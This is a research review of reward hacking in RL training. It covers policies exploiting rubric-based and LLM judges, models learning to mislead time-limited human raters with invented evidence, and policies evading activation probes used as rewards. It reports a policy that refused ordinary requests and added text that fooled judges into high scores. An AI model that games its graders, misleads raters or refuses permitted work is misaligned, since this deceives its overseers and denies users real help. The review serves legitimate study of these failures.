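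A model can exploit even a stronger judge when the grading criteria are incomplete. In the run with the stronger judge, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

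About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. This is the reverse of the problem with precision rewards, and it suggests combining the two kinds of reward, as the team from Peking University and Xiaomi did by pairing a faithfulness verdict with a list of key points.

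The stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. Even in science, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time. Wrong verdicts can't fully explain the remaining loss, because the panel favored the trained model's answers when it used the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and used language models for all comparisons of overall quality, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

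Policies don't find every flaw in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on scorer errors, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but not the other two. They took longer to find biases less related to the task. An automated auditor detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for such experiments.

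### Answers that fool several judges

Using several judges from different companies, as FACTS Grounding does, protects against the quirks of any one model but not against tricks that work on all of them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) reports such a trick.

GPT-OSS-120B scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models were trained as judges to predict its scores. Some judges gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the resulting policies.

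Policies trained against the direct judges eventually earned almost the highest possible scores from those judges but low scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall in the GPT-OSS-120B scores and raised their peak, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges kept improving by GPT-OSS-120B's scores, while the policy trained against the 14-billion-parameter direct judge ended up with low scores. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't explain this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, the direct judge scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, so a developer choosing between them by agreement would have picked the direct judge.

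But the high scores also came from exploitation. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the smaller reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that misled judges into rating the refusals highly. This still worked on GPT-OSS-120B after they changed that judge's instructions to warn against the trick. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

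Even a held-out judge from a different company than the training judge can therefore approve answers that no reader would want. A faithfulness scorer might also miss this trick, since several accept refusals. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem.

### Human raters with three minutes

People are less reliable when they can't read the whole source. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The reward came from a model of human approval, one version of which was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on users' votes on general chatbot answers.

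Thirty-five people then judged the model's answers to 250 questions. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Other readers with no time limit had already established the correct answers. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward model learned from | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
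|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Raters approved more of the model's answers after training, though hardly more of them were correct. In the first version, the raters did worse than random guessing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes both times, and more than 70% of them made more errors after the training, so a few careless raters can't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it misled people much less often when it was wrong.

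The model trained for approval invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and contradicted itself less. A faithfulness scorer could catch an invented quotation, because the source doesn't contain it, but it would be less likely to flag a real quotation that supports the wrong conclusion.

The time limit probably matters a great deal. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace, so the raters had to rely partly on the model's argument. This is less of a problem for checks with shorter sources or smaller tasks, such as those in Roit and colleagues' experiment. But when people don't have time to read the documents, a human check is weak evidence that training worked.

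### Probes as rewards

A scorer can also use information from inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of a text from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, used probes as rewards to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B. The model answered questions from memory, so the experiment concerns factuality. A probe for faithfulness would have to detect whether a given document supports a claim.

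Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims in Gemma's answers and Gemma's attempts to correct them. Prasad and colleagues trained four probes to reproduce these labels from Gemma's activations:

1. One finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. Another estimates whether the claim is a hallucination. If it probably is, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short note to that effect.
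3. A third probe grades retractions.
4. A fourth grades corrections.

The last two probes supply the reward, which is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma model, one for whether the note is readable and one for whether it is on topic. During training, these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the note, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations.

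### The 58% reduction

The headline result is that hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of this fall came from the system around the model.

| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model, with notes kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Original model, with notes inserted into the answer | About 31% |
| Trained model, with the best of 32 notes inserted each time | 58% |

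For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the trained model would produce about 90 without the notes. Inserting notes that correct or retract claims as the answer is written prevents another 35, because the model makes fewer mistakes after reading a correction. The corrections and retractions themselves remove 13 more. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, reports that inserting notes reduced later hallucinations by 24.9% even without training.

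The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so a drop in claims does not explain this reduction, though inserting the notes lowered the count to 59.1. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. However, Gemini also graded the hallucinations, using much the same procedure that had produced the probes' training labels. If it misjudged certain claims, the probes may have learned the same mistakes, and the evaluation would not reveal them.

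Probes are far cheaper than a judge that searches the web. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, about 90 times the $3,818 for the probes. The lower figure covers only the computation of rewards. It excludes the one-time cost of having Gemini label the probes' training examples.

### Whether the probe still works after training

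A probe used as a reward might stop working, because the policy could learn to write text that fools it. Prasad and colleagues tested this by using the two reward probes to choose among 32 notes, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with those from the trained model. The chosen notes successfully corrected or retracted almost the same share of hallucinations both times. This was a single run, but it suggests that training had not ruined the probes.

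The evidence is less complete on whether training made the probes worse at detecting hallucinations. On the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes found only 56% of all hallucinations. There is no matching figure for the original model. Prasad and colleagues think writing good corrections was easier for the model than fooling the probes, and say that longer training might change this.

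A student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy's *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), had the opposite result. It trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles that required combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Given one right and one wrong solution, a probe on the model's activations ranked the right one higher 98% of the time.

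Using the probe to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. But when the probe's score was used as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points in one run and 22 in another. The policy had learned stylistic features that accompanied correct solutions in the probe's training data. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact arithmetic check prevented the drop but did not significantly raise accuracy.

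Several differences might explain why only one of the probes kept working during training. The arithmetic probe read the policy's own activations, while Goodfire's read those of a frozen copy. With a frozen copy, the policy can't raise its score by changing its activations, but it can still do so by changing its style. Goodfire's reward also covered only short notes and included two other ratings, and Goodfire's model was 24 times as large.

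A probe's design also affects how easily a model can evade it. The arithmetic probe read the activations at a single point in the text, while Goodfire's probes used attention to combine information from many tokens. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes, which averaged the activations or read only the last token, were very sensitive to length, and policies easily evaded them as answers grew longer during training. A probe that used attention was much less sensitive to length and could still detect exploitation in one part of a long answer.
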